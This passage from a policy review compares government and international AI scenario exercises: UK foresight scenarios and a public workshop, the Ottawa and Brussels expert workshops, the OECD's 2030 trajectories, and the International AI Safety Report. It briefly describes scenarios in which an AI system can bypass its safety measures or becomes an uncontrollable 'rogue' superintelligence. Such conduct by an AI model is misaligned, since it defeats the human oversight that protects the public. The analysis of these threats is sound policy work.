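The rule lets officials see what a policy would change. For example, a law that requires a licence to train very large models might work in Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, where a regulator would have only a few companies to deal with. The same law would miss the danger in Unpredictable Advanced AI, because the breakthrough there comes from people who combine smaller systems and need far less computing power. Officials couldn't make this comparison if every scenario already included a licence. GO-Science similarly concludes that rules may have to cover anyone who develops or uses a capable open system,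 not only its creators.

Assuming that the government introduces no new policies makes the scenarios less realistic. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, the intelligence services learn that terrorists are using AI to develop biological weapons, and the government still does not act. The office concedes that it is "implausible" for the UK to do nothing before 2030. Almost any proposal will look good compared with doing nothing, so testing policies against these scenarios can exaggerate their benefits.

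Leaving out the UK's own actions affects some parts of the scenarios more than others. The UK has little control over how fast American companies improve their models, so the omission barely changes that part. The UK has far more control over benefits, training, schools and hospitals, so the scenarios are least realistic about social outcomes such as long-term unemployment. Departments that work on these should also test their plans against a version that includes existing commitments.

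The office's second decision was to exclude any scenario that was "largely benign or favourable". Its reason was that most of the experts thought good outcomes would need government intervention. If they were right, a policy-off scenario could not turn out well.

Focusing on difficult scenarios is also practical, because officials have time for only a few tests and a plan is more likely to fail in a difficult world than in an easy one. Each scenario still lists opportunities, and the office points out where tighter rules could hold back innovation or productivity.

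The argument still depends on the experts being right. Officials also can't use the scenarios as evidence that intervention is necessary, because the scenarios start from that assumption. And because none of the scenarios describes a good future, officials rarely have to test a cautious policy against the most obvious challenge to it, a world where AI would have gone well and the policy got in the way.

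The office also wrote a "vision of a positive AI future". It describes benefits such as faster drug design and more personal teaching, but includes no scores or sequence of events leading to that future. To use it, officials would first have to turn it into a scenario, then work backwards to identify the steps needed to reach it, a method the office calls backcasting.

The policy-off rule is easier to defend than the decision to leave out a favourable scenario, because it serves the test the scenarios were made for. Making one of the five scenarios favourable would have had few drawbacks and made the set harder to misread. The Government Office for Science now seems to agree in part, since its 2026 principles include a balance of risks and opportunities.

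### What 32 members of the public thought

The office and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, hired the research company Thinks to find out how the public felt about the scenarios. Thinks brought together 32 people with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI in three locations. Each person attended two workshops.

At the first workshop, held in person, participants discussed what they already knew and considered the relative importance of safety, capability, use and constraints (including regulation). They then read about the five scenarios and revisited their priorities. At the second, held online, they reviewed the researchers' analysis and discussed who should deal with the risks.

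Participants wanted AI to be useful, but they agreed that safety should always come first. They were more comfortable giving up capability than safety, and they expected the government and regulators to keep AI safe and protect jobs.

The participants' favourite scenario was AI Disappoints. One said, "Society is still here, and jobs are still here." Some thought it ideal, even if it meant that money spent on AI had been wasted. But all five scenarios described troubled futures, and none included powerful AI that a government had managed well, so the result cannot show that participants would have rejected such a future.

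Some of the wording may have added to participants' fears. In the main report, the system in the scenario Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge is so general that it is "impossible to evaluate across all applications". In the table summarising participants' views, the same system may be able to bypass its safety measures. One participant objected that AI could "bypass security", which suggests that the group saw the table's more frightening version.

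The definitions also favoured safety. Thinks defined a safer system as more reliable, better understood and appropriately used, which nobody would oppose, and constraints as anything that could slow AI development. This put the benefits of caution under safety and its drawback, slower development, under constraints, although participants did discuss the trade-off and several accepted it.

Facilitators reminded participants that the scenarios were negative by design and that better futures were plausible. GO-Science accepts that the material probably made risks easier to imagine than opportunities. It adds that participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenarios, which is its best evidence that the material did not create the concern. But it doesn't report the first set of priorities separately from the second, so readers can't tell how much the scenarios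 changed participants' priorities.

The office also cites larger surveys, which found more positive views. In one by the Office for National Statistics, most people expected AI to have a neutral to positive effect on society. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found broadly positive attitudes to many uses but concern about some, such as driverless cars. These findings don't conflict with those of the workshops, because people can like AI and still put safety first. The workshops help explain why people worry, but 32 participants are too few to show how common those worries are. The office says it had to work faster and on a smaller scale than it wanted, and the experts it consulted called for a much larger exercise.

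### The 2025 turning points

Each scenario comes with a short list of "key turning points in 2025" explaining how the world got onto that path. Readers can now compare these with what happened. The office wrote them well before 2025 and apparently did not revise them before publication, since the report still describes Sweden as about to join NATO, and Sweden joined in March 2024.

The table covers the turning points that are easiest to check. Most of the evidence comes from the Government Office for Science's 2026 summary of recent changes.

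| Scenario | Turning point for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts a key chipmaker, and only the big laboratories can afford the limited supply | No such disruption. The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source researchers make progress with systems that need less computing power | Partly. DeepSeek trained its system at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, but it is a company and not a loose community |
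| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Data-centre shortages push developers towards narrow systems | Leading systems became more general, handling text, images, audio and video and carrying out longer tasks |
| AI "Wild West" | Capable, competitively priced AI from authoritarian states goes on sale worldwide | Yes. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 fits closely |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A major architectural breakthrough calms fears that scaling has reached its limits | Partly. Models began to reason through problems before acting, though this is more a way of training and running them than a new architecture |
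| AI Disappoints | An "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis as investors pull out | No. ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, and developers' revenues multiplied |

It would be unfair to judge the scenarios by counting how many of these events happened. Scenarios are not forecasts, and the office gave none of the events a probability. Most of the events were bound not to happen, because the scenarios conflict with each other. Investors can't, for example, abandon AI and pour money into it in the same year. The office also expected the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios, and so far it has.

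The comparison shows which turning points work as warning signs. The AI bust is a good one because everyone would notice a financial crisis. The low-priced foreign AI is also good because it specifies where the product comes from and why people would buy it. Others are almost useless. "High levels of inflation lasted longer than expected" doesn't specify an inflation rate or whose expectations it means. Outsiders can't see whether hostile actors are tracking open-source research. Competition between laboratories did lead to more capable systems, but it was already doing so in 2023.

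AI Disappoints can still be useful for planning, even though the AI bust it describes didn't happen by the date it gave. A bust could still happen before 2030, and it would do more damage now that companies have invested so much more. A department that used the scenario to plan for a crash should keep its plan but stop relying on the original date.

The DeepSeek case is the most impressive match, especially since the evidence paper had not named DeepSeek among the possible new competitors. But few people outside government could have used the warning, because the office published it three months after DeepSeek's release.

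Open access also came about under different conditions from those the experts expected. In the Wild West scenario, AI is only moderately capable, and GO-Science's lesson concerns what happens if "development slows down and smaller businesses or non-US developers catch up". In reality, the leaders kept improving quickly and Chinese developers stayed close behind them. The experts had paired open access with low capability because they thought open developers would catch up only if the leaders stalled.

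Unpredictable Advanced AI is the only scenario that combines high capability with open access. If the office had rejected that combination, as in the first step of the illustration above, none of its scenarios would have prepared officials for strong open models during rapid progress.

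## Expert workshops in Ottawa and Brussels

A workshop is the quickest way for a government to hear from many experts at once, since the discussion takes only a day or two. The UK used workshops as one stage of a longer project, while the organisers in Ottawa and Brussels wrote up a single workshop as a standalone report.

The Brussels workshop, on 26 and 27 October 2023, was about what AI might do for European science by 2035. It began the day after the UK published its papers on frontier AI. The Ottawa workshop, on 26 March 2025, dealt with AI and national security up to 2030.

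The discussions were brief, but organising them and publishing the results took months. The Brussels organisers called for nominations in July 2023 and published their report in April 2024. The Ottawa report cites a paper from February 2026, so it came out at least ten months after the workshop.

### One day in Ottawa

The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people came, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote up the results for CIGI in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

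Participants received a background paper in advance. They discussed its scenarios in breakout groups, then met in a closing plenary. Facilitators from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, ran two of the breakout groups. No timetable was published, so it is unclear how long each group had or whether anyone discussed more than one scenario.

The scenarios combine three uncertainties:

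- **Capability in 2030.** Progress stalls, reaches a plateau, stays fast, accelerates to AGI, or becomes exponential and produces artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks.
- **Controllability.** Users either can or can't reliably make AI systems do what they intend.
- **Actors at the frontier.** There are many leading developers, a few close rivals, or one with an unassailable lead.

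This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which the authors took five scenarios.

| Scenario | Capability in 2030 | Can people control it? | Who has it | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely above the 2026 level | Yes | Many companies and countries | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, but short of AGI | Mostly | Many companies and countries | Economic disruption, and people gradually losing their say in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
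| Hypercompetition | ASI | Yes | Two or more rivals | War between them | Cooperate internationally to avoid conflict |
| Hyperpower | ASI | Yes | One company or government | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that ASI serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | ASI | No | Nobody, in effect | Human extinction | Cooperate to stop anyone building it |

The workshop split Hypercompetition into a version with rival companies and one with rival states, and split Hyperpower into an American and a Chinese version. That made seven discussions, five of them about superintelligence.

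The main conclusion on capability was that governments must prepare for the full range of possible futures, including AGI or ASI within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that it could take as little as one or two years. They argue that even a 5% chance of this would be too serious to ignore, though they don't claim that it is likely.

The groups saw many security risks from AI well short of AGI. The group on AI Stall concluded that adoption would transform national security even if the technology stopped improving. In the Precarious Precipice scenario, a country that adopts too little AI falls behind its rivals, while one that adopts too much becomes dependent on systems that may fail, and its people may forget how to do the work themselves. No country can easily keep to a sensible middle level unless its competitors do the same, so the authors want international limits.

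The group on an American superintelligence thought the mere belief that a country was close to ASI could be enough to cause a war, because a rival might strike before the gap became too wide. A government would therefore have to manage other countries' beliefs about its AI as well as the AI itself.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort their policy proposals into "no regrets" actions, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Governments would normally carry out the first kind and keep the second ready. The authors suggest that governments may need to implement both kinds as soon as possible, and call the costs "relatively modest" given the stakes. This is hard to accept for the whole list, because some of the bets conflict. Those for AI Stall include removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while those for Precarious Precipice include joint international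 limits on adoption, if needed. A government could prepare for both but couldn't fully carry them out at the same time.

### Two days in Brussels

The Brussels workshop was part of the response to a formal request for advice. In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, a senior European Commissioner, asked the EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors how the Commission could speed up the responsible use of AI in research. The advisors and SAPEA, a consortium of European academy networks, both belong to the EU's Scientific Advice Mechanism. SAPEA organised the workshop, and the School of International Futures, a foresight organisation, designed and ran it.

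Beforehand, the 27 experts received the scoping paper for the request, a short introduction to foresight and a draft literature review. SAPEA's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) includes the full programme, which has just under ten hours of sessions.

On the first morning, participants used a random collection of postcards to prompt ideas about neglected topics. They passed the ideas around and refined them into nine topics, then five themes, with one group for each theme. After lunch they had 90 minutes to explore the effects of change. One technique was the futures wheel, in which people write down a change, then its effects, then the effects of those effects. A chain might start with AI taking over much of the writing and reviewing of papers. Datasets could then replace papers as scientists' main output, and the pressure to "publish or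 perish" might disappear.

Each group then combined several effects into a picture of 2035 and presented it as the cover of a popular science magazine. The next morning they compared that future with the present and spent 90 minutes on the opportunities, gaps and obstacles between the two. Participants then chose their own topics for a 50-minute open session. They had ten minutes for the final exercise, on takeaways and priorities for Europe.

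Participants expected AI to be widely used in 2035 to analyse data and test hypotheses, with curiosity and creativity still left to people. They thought it unlikely that AI would come up with original ideas, such as mathematical theorems, a view that already looked too cautious by 2026. Participants also expected scientists to divide over results that AI can't explain, with some looking for the explanation themselves and others using the results if tests showed that they worked.

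The policy ideas included certifying training datasets, labelling AI-made work, funding research for decades at a time and providing AI-free spaces for people who don't want to use the technology. The most developed proposal, from the open session, was for a Brussels AI Network (BRAIN) Institute, inspired partly by the physics laboratory CERN, with a central hub, satellite centres across Europe and a shared cloud platform. Other ideas would be hard for an official to use, such as a story in which a robot scientist accused of plagiarism stands trial before a human committee, loses its body and lives on as software.

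### How much the background paper decides

The Ottawa organisers made the most important choices before the discussions began, when they selected the scenarios. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) appears in 6 of the 30 combinations but in three of the five scenarios. The organisers say they favoured extreme scenarios because these are harder to handle and governments tend to neglect them. They skipped AGI because they expected it to lead to ASI almost immediately. They admit that human control of ASI seems very unlikely, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

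Those are defensible reasons for choosing what to discuss, but the agenda strongly shaped the "overarching finding" that governments must prepare for possible superintelligence. Participants who spend most of the day on superintelligence will produce many recommendations about it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report no vote or estimate of how likely the group thought superintelligence was, so the workshop adds little evidence that it will arrive by 2030.

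The background paper can also shape smaller conclusions. In the plenary, one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled ASI. The observation may be right, but it partly repeats what participants had read, because the organisers' description of Hyperpower already gives global tyranny as the main danger.

CIGI also believes that global AI risks will require international governance, and the initiative it set up to advance such governance co-hosted the workshop. International cooperation is the suggested response to all three ASI scenarios. The organisers may well be right, but a host with no position might have included a scenario in which a treaty fails or makes things worse.

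The paper's influence is difficult to measure because the published version is not the one participants read. The authors call it an adaptation, and it refers to AI in 2026. Ideas may also have moved from the discussion into the paper. For example, "citizen defence brigades" appear both in the notes on the Rogue ASI discussion and in the authors' list of policies. An outsider can't tell whether the participants repeated the paper or the authors added the participants' idea afterwards. Publishing the original paper as an annex would have settled this.

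To compensate, the paper explains how the scenarios were chosen, lists many variables that were left out and encourages readers to change the assumptions. Participants were invited to comment on a draft, and the notes from the discussions are in a separate appendix. The published scenarios give anyone who controls ASI "effective omnipotence" over anyone who doesn't, but the notes show that several people in the plenary wanted to look for its weak points. Others doubted that ASI would solve the world's main problems, since many persist for lack of political will rather than ideas.

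The Brussels organisers gave participants much more freedom, letting them choose the themes and write the scenarios. Even so, the organisers asked them what "impetus" AI could give to science, and on the second morning had them work out how to ensure its responsible uptake. Anyone who thought scientists should adopt AI more slowly would have had to dispute the premise of the brief. Letting five groups invent their own futures also produced a long list of ideas that nobody had compared or ranked. The UK's approach, in which experts voted on a shortlist, falls between those used in Ottawa and Brussels.

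### The Chatham House Rule

Both workshops used the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal the speaker's identity or employer. This lets officials speak without appearing to announce government policy, and company staff criticise their industry without risking their jobs.

The Ottawa discussion of AI Stall shows both the benefit and the drawback of not naming speakers. Participants warned that security services might miss important changes because of institutional inertia. An intelligence officer could hardly say that in public. But the notes don't show who said it, so readers can't tell whether it is valuable evidence from an insider or a common complaint about bureaucracies from an academic who has never worked in a security service.

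Knowing who supported a recommendation matters more when the recommendation is drastic. One recommendation "raised by the workshop participants" is that nobody should develop AGI or ASI anywhere until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. A minister would want to know whether the intelligence officials supported this, whether the industry representatives objected, or whether one researcher suggested it and the group never discussed it.

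The discussions of a single superpower have the same problem. The group that considered an American superintelligence debated both its benefits and its dangers, while the notes on a Chinese one record no benefits, and some participants said it would mean the end of the world. These could be the considered views of China specialists or the first reactions of other participants. The words "some" and "multiple" don't show how widely a view was held, because in a small breakout group either could mean two people.

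SAPEA offsets the problem better by publishing the experts' names and affiliations, so readers can at least see what knowledge was available. That would hardly have been possible in Ottawa, where intelligence staff attended. SAPEA also required the experts to declare their interests, but by its own account it made the declarations available only to participants, as printed copies at the venue, which doesn't help later readers of the report. Its statistics on the group also need correcting, because the shares of men and women add up to 90% and the percentages fit a group of 28, not 27.

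Organisers can protect individuals and still give readers some numbers. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey of American practitioners, kept all responses confidential but published percentages and a breakdown of where respondents worked. It reported that 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among their top three threats. That survey took months, but workshop organisers could run an anonymous poll in minutes at the end of a session. Even more simply, the Brussels organisers could have counted how many of the five groups raised each idea, since they had a note-taker at every table and recorded the discussions.

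### What governments did with the results

The Brussels workshop had a clear route into policy. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), the formal advice to the Commission, drew on an evidence review, literature reviews and "targeted workshops and interviews". Its first recommendation includes creating a publicly funded European institute for AI in science, spread over several sites. According to European Interest's *A new European institute for AI in science*, two commissioners received the advice on 15 April 2024, the same day SAPEA published the workshop report.

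The proposed institute strongly resembles BRAIN, and the advisors shared the workshop's interest in data quality and greener AI. The resemblance doesn't prove that the idea came from the workshop, because the advisors had several other sources. The European Commission was still collecting views a year later. In *The European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025), the Commission describes an online workshop in May 2025 where 76 researchers contributed to a forthcoming strategy.

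In Canada, the Ottawa scenarios have a documented use in public debate but not in a government decision. The government released a national AI strategy in June 2026. *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Network for Strategic Analysis, says the strategy does not address security and military matters. Eom's *AI for All, Security for Whom* (2026) is slightly less critical, describing the strategy as an industrial policy that uses the vocabulary of a security document. Neither description suggests that the scenarios had much influence on the strategy, though they may have influenced classified work.

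Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, a contributor to the Network for Strategic Analysis collection, cited the workshop in criticising the AI strategy. He wrote that the workshop had concluded that governments must prepare now for "human-level or superhuman systems within five years". The report refers to the *possibility* of such systems, among a range of outcomes that also includes a stall in progress. Devlen's summary omits the word "possibility", which makes a scenario sound more like a forecast. He hoped that Canada's long-awaited National Security Strategy would address the risks that the AI strategy had left out.

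## Two international reviews of AI progress to 2030

Two international reviews of AI published on 3 February 2026 both concluded that progress by 2030 could range from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration. Both drew mainly on published research, unlike the exercises in Ottawa and Brussels, and used experts to interpret that research or check drafts.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body best known for its economic research, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which sets out four scenarios as a baseline for governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is much broader, covering what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. It belongs to a series that governments requested at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

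### The OECD's nine interviews

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature, projected recent trends and interviewed nine experts, using information available up to October 2025. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the draft scenarios, and nine national delegations contributed.

The nine interviewees were chosen for their deep knowledge of computer science or robotics. Eight worked at universities in Europe, Asia and the Americas, and one worked at the UK AI Security Institute. None is listed with an AI company. None was interviewed as a specialist in economics or energy, although the scenarios depend heavily on continued investment and sufficient power supplies.

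The interviewers asked experts eight questions, including what AI would reliably do in 2030, what it would still fail to do, how much human help it would need and what evidence supported their views. The last question was when, if ever, AI working almost alone would outperform people on most relevant capabilities. The interviewers did not ask for probabilities or for a choice between scenarios, so OECD staff had to match the answers to the scenarios.

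The experts had "high uncertainty and low confidence" about the pace of progress. They expected faster gains in mathematics, programming and digital assistants, and slower ones in robotics, creativity and open-ended work with other people. They disagreed about whether better reasoning on short problems would lead to better long-term planning.

The experts expected AI performance in 2030 to match the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues at its recent pace. Some also thought human-level or superhuman AI was plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would match people even over decades. The experts' expectation of the middle scenarios is probably the paper's most useful result for an official, but it appears in the fourth chapter and is missing from the executive summary, which reports that the experts were very uncertain and agreed that no scenario could be ruled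 out.

### The four scenarios

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Scores (1–5) | Software task AI completes half the time | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but makes mistakes and needs detailed prompts and review | 2–3 | 4 hours | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days | 2–4 | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
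| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the direction | 3–4 | 24 days | Moore's law, the regular doubling of chips' computing power |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, though most robots still lag | 4–5 | Over a month | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The scores come from the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which are still in trial. They rate AI on nine abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity, vision and physical manipulation, with level 5 roughly equal to human performance. Problem solving, for example, stays at 2 if progress stalls and reaches 3, 4 or 5 in the other scenarios. Physical manipulation stays at 2 if progress stalls or slows.

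Hobbs and colleagues start each scenario from scores that describe AI in late 2024, but treat them as the 2025 level. In between, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The scenario in which progress stalls therefore gives AI in 2030 the same scores it had more than a year before the paper came out.

The task lengths extend METR's time horizons. The projection starts from a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes for software tasks and uses a doubling time of seven months. That allows about eight doublings before mid-2030, a 256-fold increase to roughly 35,000 minutes, or 24 days.

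These are 24-hour days. A person working eight hours a day would need about 73 working days, so an official who reads "24 days" as working days will underestimate the scenario by a factor of three. The paper doesn't point this out, though it defines a month as 43,830 minutes, which counts all 24 hours of each day.

In the stalled scenario, the task length doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last (7 months, then 9.1, then 11.8), and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time than the last.

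The 10% is a guess. The review calculates that 30% would bring the accelerating scenario forward to 2027 and 3% would delay it to 2034. The assumption also makes the projected task length infinite within six years, because doublings that take 7 months, 6.3 months, 5.7 months and so on add up to only 70 months, however many there are. The review avoids this by stopping at a task length of one month, on the grounds that task length is no longer a useful measure beyond that. It describes the projections as one input among many.

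### Why the OECD kept all four

Hobbs and colleagues list evidence for and against each scenario. One argument for a stall is that the gains from making models bigger may be shrinking. In one public ranking, users did not prefer GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, to an updated version of GPT-4o, which is probably much smaller. But GPT-4.5 did better on a range of tests, and Hobbs and colleagues think at least some improvement is likely even if scaling helps less than expected.

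The case for continued progress relies on computing power. The amount used to train the largest models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and the review cites an estimate that this growth could continue until about 2030, when electricity would begin to run short. By then, training runs would use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's did. Nobody has attempted a training run of that size, and investors may not want to pay for one.

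Whether AI progress accelerates depends largely on whether AI speeds up AI research, and trials with software developers have had mixed results. One set of randomised trials found that coding assistants helped developers complete tasks 26% faster, and another trial found a gain of 30%. In a third study, experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had sped them up.

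The review concludes that the evidence is "insufficient to discount" any of the scenarios, and it gives no probabilities. This is a weak test, because a scenario passes unless it can be shown to be implausible. It also treats all four scenarios equally, which the review's own evidence does not support. If some further improvement is likely, a complete stall must be less likely than the other three scenarios combined.

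The review is not presented as exhaustive. It describes eight variants, including one where AI improves rapidly but remains forgetful and another where it is of little use outside a computer. It also notes that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop improving.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also commented on the UK's 2023 discussion paper, chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and leads its team of more than 30 writers, most from universities, think tanks and research institutes. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. The report is 220 pages long and has 1,451 references.

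Outside specialists review early drafts of the sections. The writers then send a combined draft to three groups:

- **An expert advisory panel.** According to Bengio's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member. The United States is not on the list of countries, although most frontier models are developed there.
- **Senior advisers.** These are 24 prominent researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu.
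- **Companies and civil society.** Eighteen companies took part, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with about 30 other organisations.

The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, so a government can object to a sentence through its nominee but can't veto it. The report makes no policy recommendations, which gives governments less to object to.

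The team also publishes shorter updates, because AI changes a lot in a year. The *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out in October 2025, nine months after the first full report, and covers only new capabilities and what they mean for risk.

On progress to 2030, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current trends as "consistent with continued improvement". It adds that progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, and that experts have reached little consensus on which is most likely. The report illustrates this range with the OECD's four scenarios. It also uses numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, for example on how much of America's electricity AI will consume.

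### The same experts in both

The two international reviews reached the same conclusion on the same day, but they share a scenario analysis and many of the same people, so neither confirms the other.

Seven of the OECD's nine interviewees had roles in the Safety Report. Bengio chaired it, and Stuart Russell, Nick Jennings, Susan Leavy, Gopal Ramchurn, Fredrik Heintz and Álvaro Soto were senior advisers. An eighth, Jonas Sandbrink, worked at the institute that helped run its secretariat. Only Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, has no obvious connection to it. Hobbs and colleagues also thank members of the Safety Report's writing team for their input.

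The two teams collaborated openly and saved effort by sharing the work. Many of these people would be sensible choices for either project. But both publications cite the same nine interviews, so the second citation adds no new evidence.

### Time, openness and disagreement

Planning for the Safety Report began in February 2025, so the report took about a year to produce. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it was about two months out of date at publication. The OECD paper was at least three months out of date when it was published. It doesn't give the dates when work started or when the interviews took place, so readers can't tell whether the experts had seen GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

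The OECD was more open about how it reached its conclusions. It published the interview questions, the names of the interviewees and the starting figures for its projections, so outsiders can repeat the arithmetic and find mistakes. For instance, the text of the annex gives GPT-5's time horizon as 217 minutes, but the projections start from 137. Somebody probably misread 2 hours 17 minutes as 217 minutes, but this did not affect the scenarios. However, the OECD did not explain what its expert group changed in the draft.

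The Safety Report names its writers, its advisers and the organisations that reviewed it. Its account of the process doesn't mention any public record of the reviewers' comments or the writers' replies. Company reviewers can correct errors about their own models, but they can also press for milder wording. A published record would let readers see which they did.

Both reviews describe disagreement mostly in words rather than numbers. The OECD writes that "some" experts found a stall plausible, although it interviewed only nine and could have said how many. The Safety Report has a table of things that "most experts agree" AI can and cannot do, but it doesn't explain how this agreement was established. It describes disagreement better where it can draw on forecasts. For example, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while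 skilled general forecasters gave 8%.

### Two statements checked against later results

The OECD's stalled scenario implies that in mid-2030 AI will complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 4 hours. METR's figure for February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out, was already 12 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. METR had changed its set of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's score by more than half, but this explains only part of the increase.

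Progress could still stop next year, but AI would then plateau at a higher level than the one in the paper. Officials who use the stalled scenario without updating its starting point will be testing their plans against AI that is weaker than what they can already buy. The slowing scenario may also need updating, because its figure of 2 days for mid-2030 is only three times METR's May figure, with four years left.

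The Safety Report's statement comes from its table of expert agreement, where most experts agreed that AI could not solve mathematics and science problems that require "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" (combining many ideas in one argument). A reasonable test of this is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to be hard for AI. GPT-5 reportedly solved about a quarter of them.

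By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest tier, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The best score when that tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

The part of the statement about heavy reasoning was therefore out of date within seven months, at least for mathematics. The part about novel insight is harder to judge, because every FrontierMath problem already has a known answer, and solving one is different from discovering something new. The statement was a description of AI at the end of 2025, not a forecast, and the review also warns that such reviews are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". But for most of the time until the next annual edition, a ministry that relied on the table would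 have had a poor picture of what AI could do.

### Whether such a wide range is useful

The precise statements in both reviews were soon out of date. The range from plateau to acceleration still holds, but critics could fairly object that this is because it rules out almost nothing, since it includes both AI staying at its current level and AI surpassing human intelligence. Such a wide range also lets every department choose the scenario that supports the policy it already wanted.

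The usual reply is that scenarios serve a different purpose. The UK government describes them as a way to find a course of action that can withstand a range of future conditions. On this view, officials use the range to see what conditions their plans must withstand, and a narrower range would be worse if it left out the future that actually happened.

Suppose a tax office plans to replace most of its caseworkers with AI in 2028, under a ten-year contract. If AI progress stalls, the system will still need people to give it context and check its decisions, and the office will have to rehire some of its caseworkers. If progress accelerates, the office will be stuck with an outdated system for years. A shorter contract and a core of experienced staff would help in both cases, so the office can make these changes without knowing which future is more likely.

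This works because the same changes help at both extremes, but many decisions aren't like that. Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage, but only if progress accelerates. On average it pays for itself if the chance of acceleration is above 5%. Calling acceleration "plausible" doesn't establish whether the chance is that high. The finance ministry will still have to estimate the probability, and it will probably know less about AI than the people who declined to.

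The range provides some check on overconfidence in a debate where many people are certain. Anyone who proposes a policy that works only if AI progress stalls, or only if it takes off, now has to defend that assumption against two international reviews. The Government Office for Science also kept a broad range in its 2026 scenarios, which it groups by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off.

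Still, the OECD could have given officials more guidance without claiming to predict the future. Its experts expected one of the two middle scenarios but thought the extremes were possible. One sentence saying so in the executive summary would have helped a department with limited time decide which scenarios to plan for in detail and which to use as stress tests.

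## The UK's 2026 revision of its AI scenarios

On 15 June 2026 the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which replaces the scenarios the office wrote in 2023. The office worked with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The first set had been public for only about a year, but the evidence behind it was nearly three years old. According to the office, departments across government had used the old scenarios and were still asking for them.

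### What the office kept and what it changed

The office reviewed its five critical uncertainties and decided they still covered the main questions. It also kept the scores from 1 to 5 and the policy-off rule. It replaced all the evidence, using desk research, workshops with government departments and peer review by outside experts.

The biggest change to the framework was a sixth uncertainty, labour displacement, which the office had previously treated as part of adoption. Under the old framework, "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scored only 3 for use, even though it described AI putting large numbers of people out of work. The office now accepts that job losses on that scale would require a great many firms to adopt AI, and it gave the successor scenario a 5. With separate scales, it can also describe a world where AI is widely used but most people keep their jobs.

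Six uncertainties with two extremes each give 64 combinations, twice as many as before. The office says it used the same method as in 2023, but it describes no new shortlist and no new vote. In an annex, it matches each new scenario to an old one and explains what changed. The office seems to have revised its five existing scenarios rather than chosen five from scratch, so a combination that the experts passed over in 2023 had little chance of being included.

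The annex contains at least one mistake. It says the access score for the mildest scenario rose from 1 to 2, but the scenario itself lists the score as 3.

### Five scenarios on three trajectories

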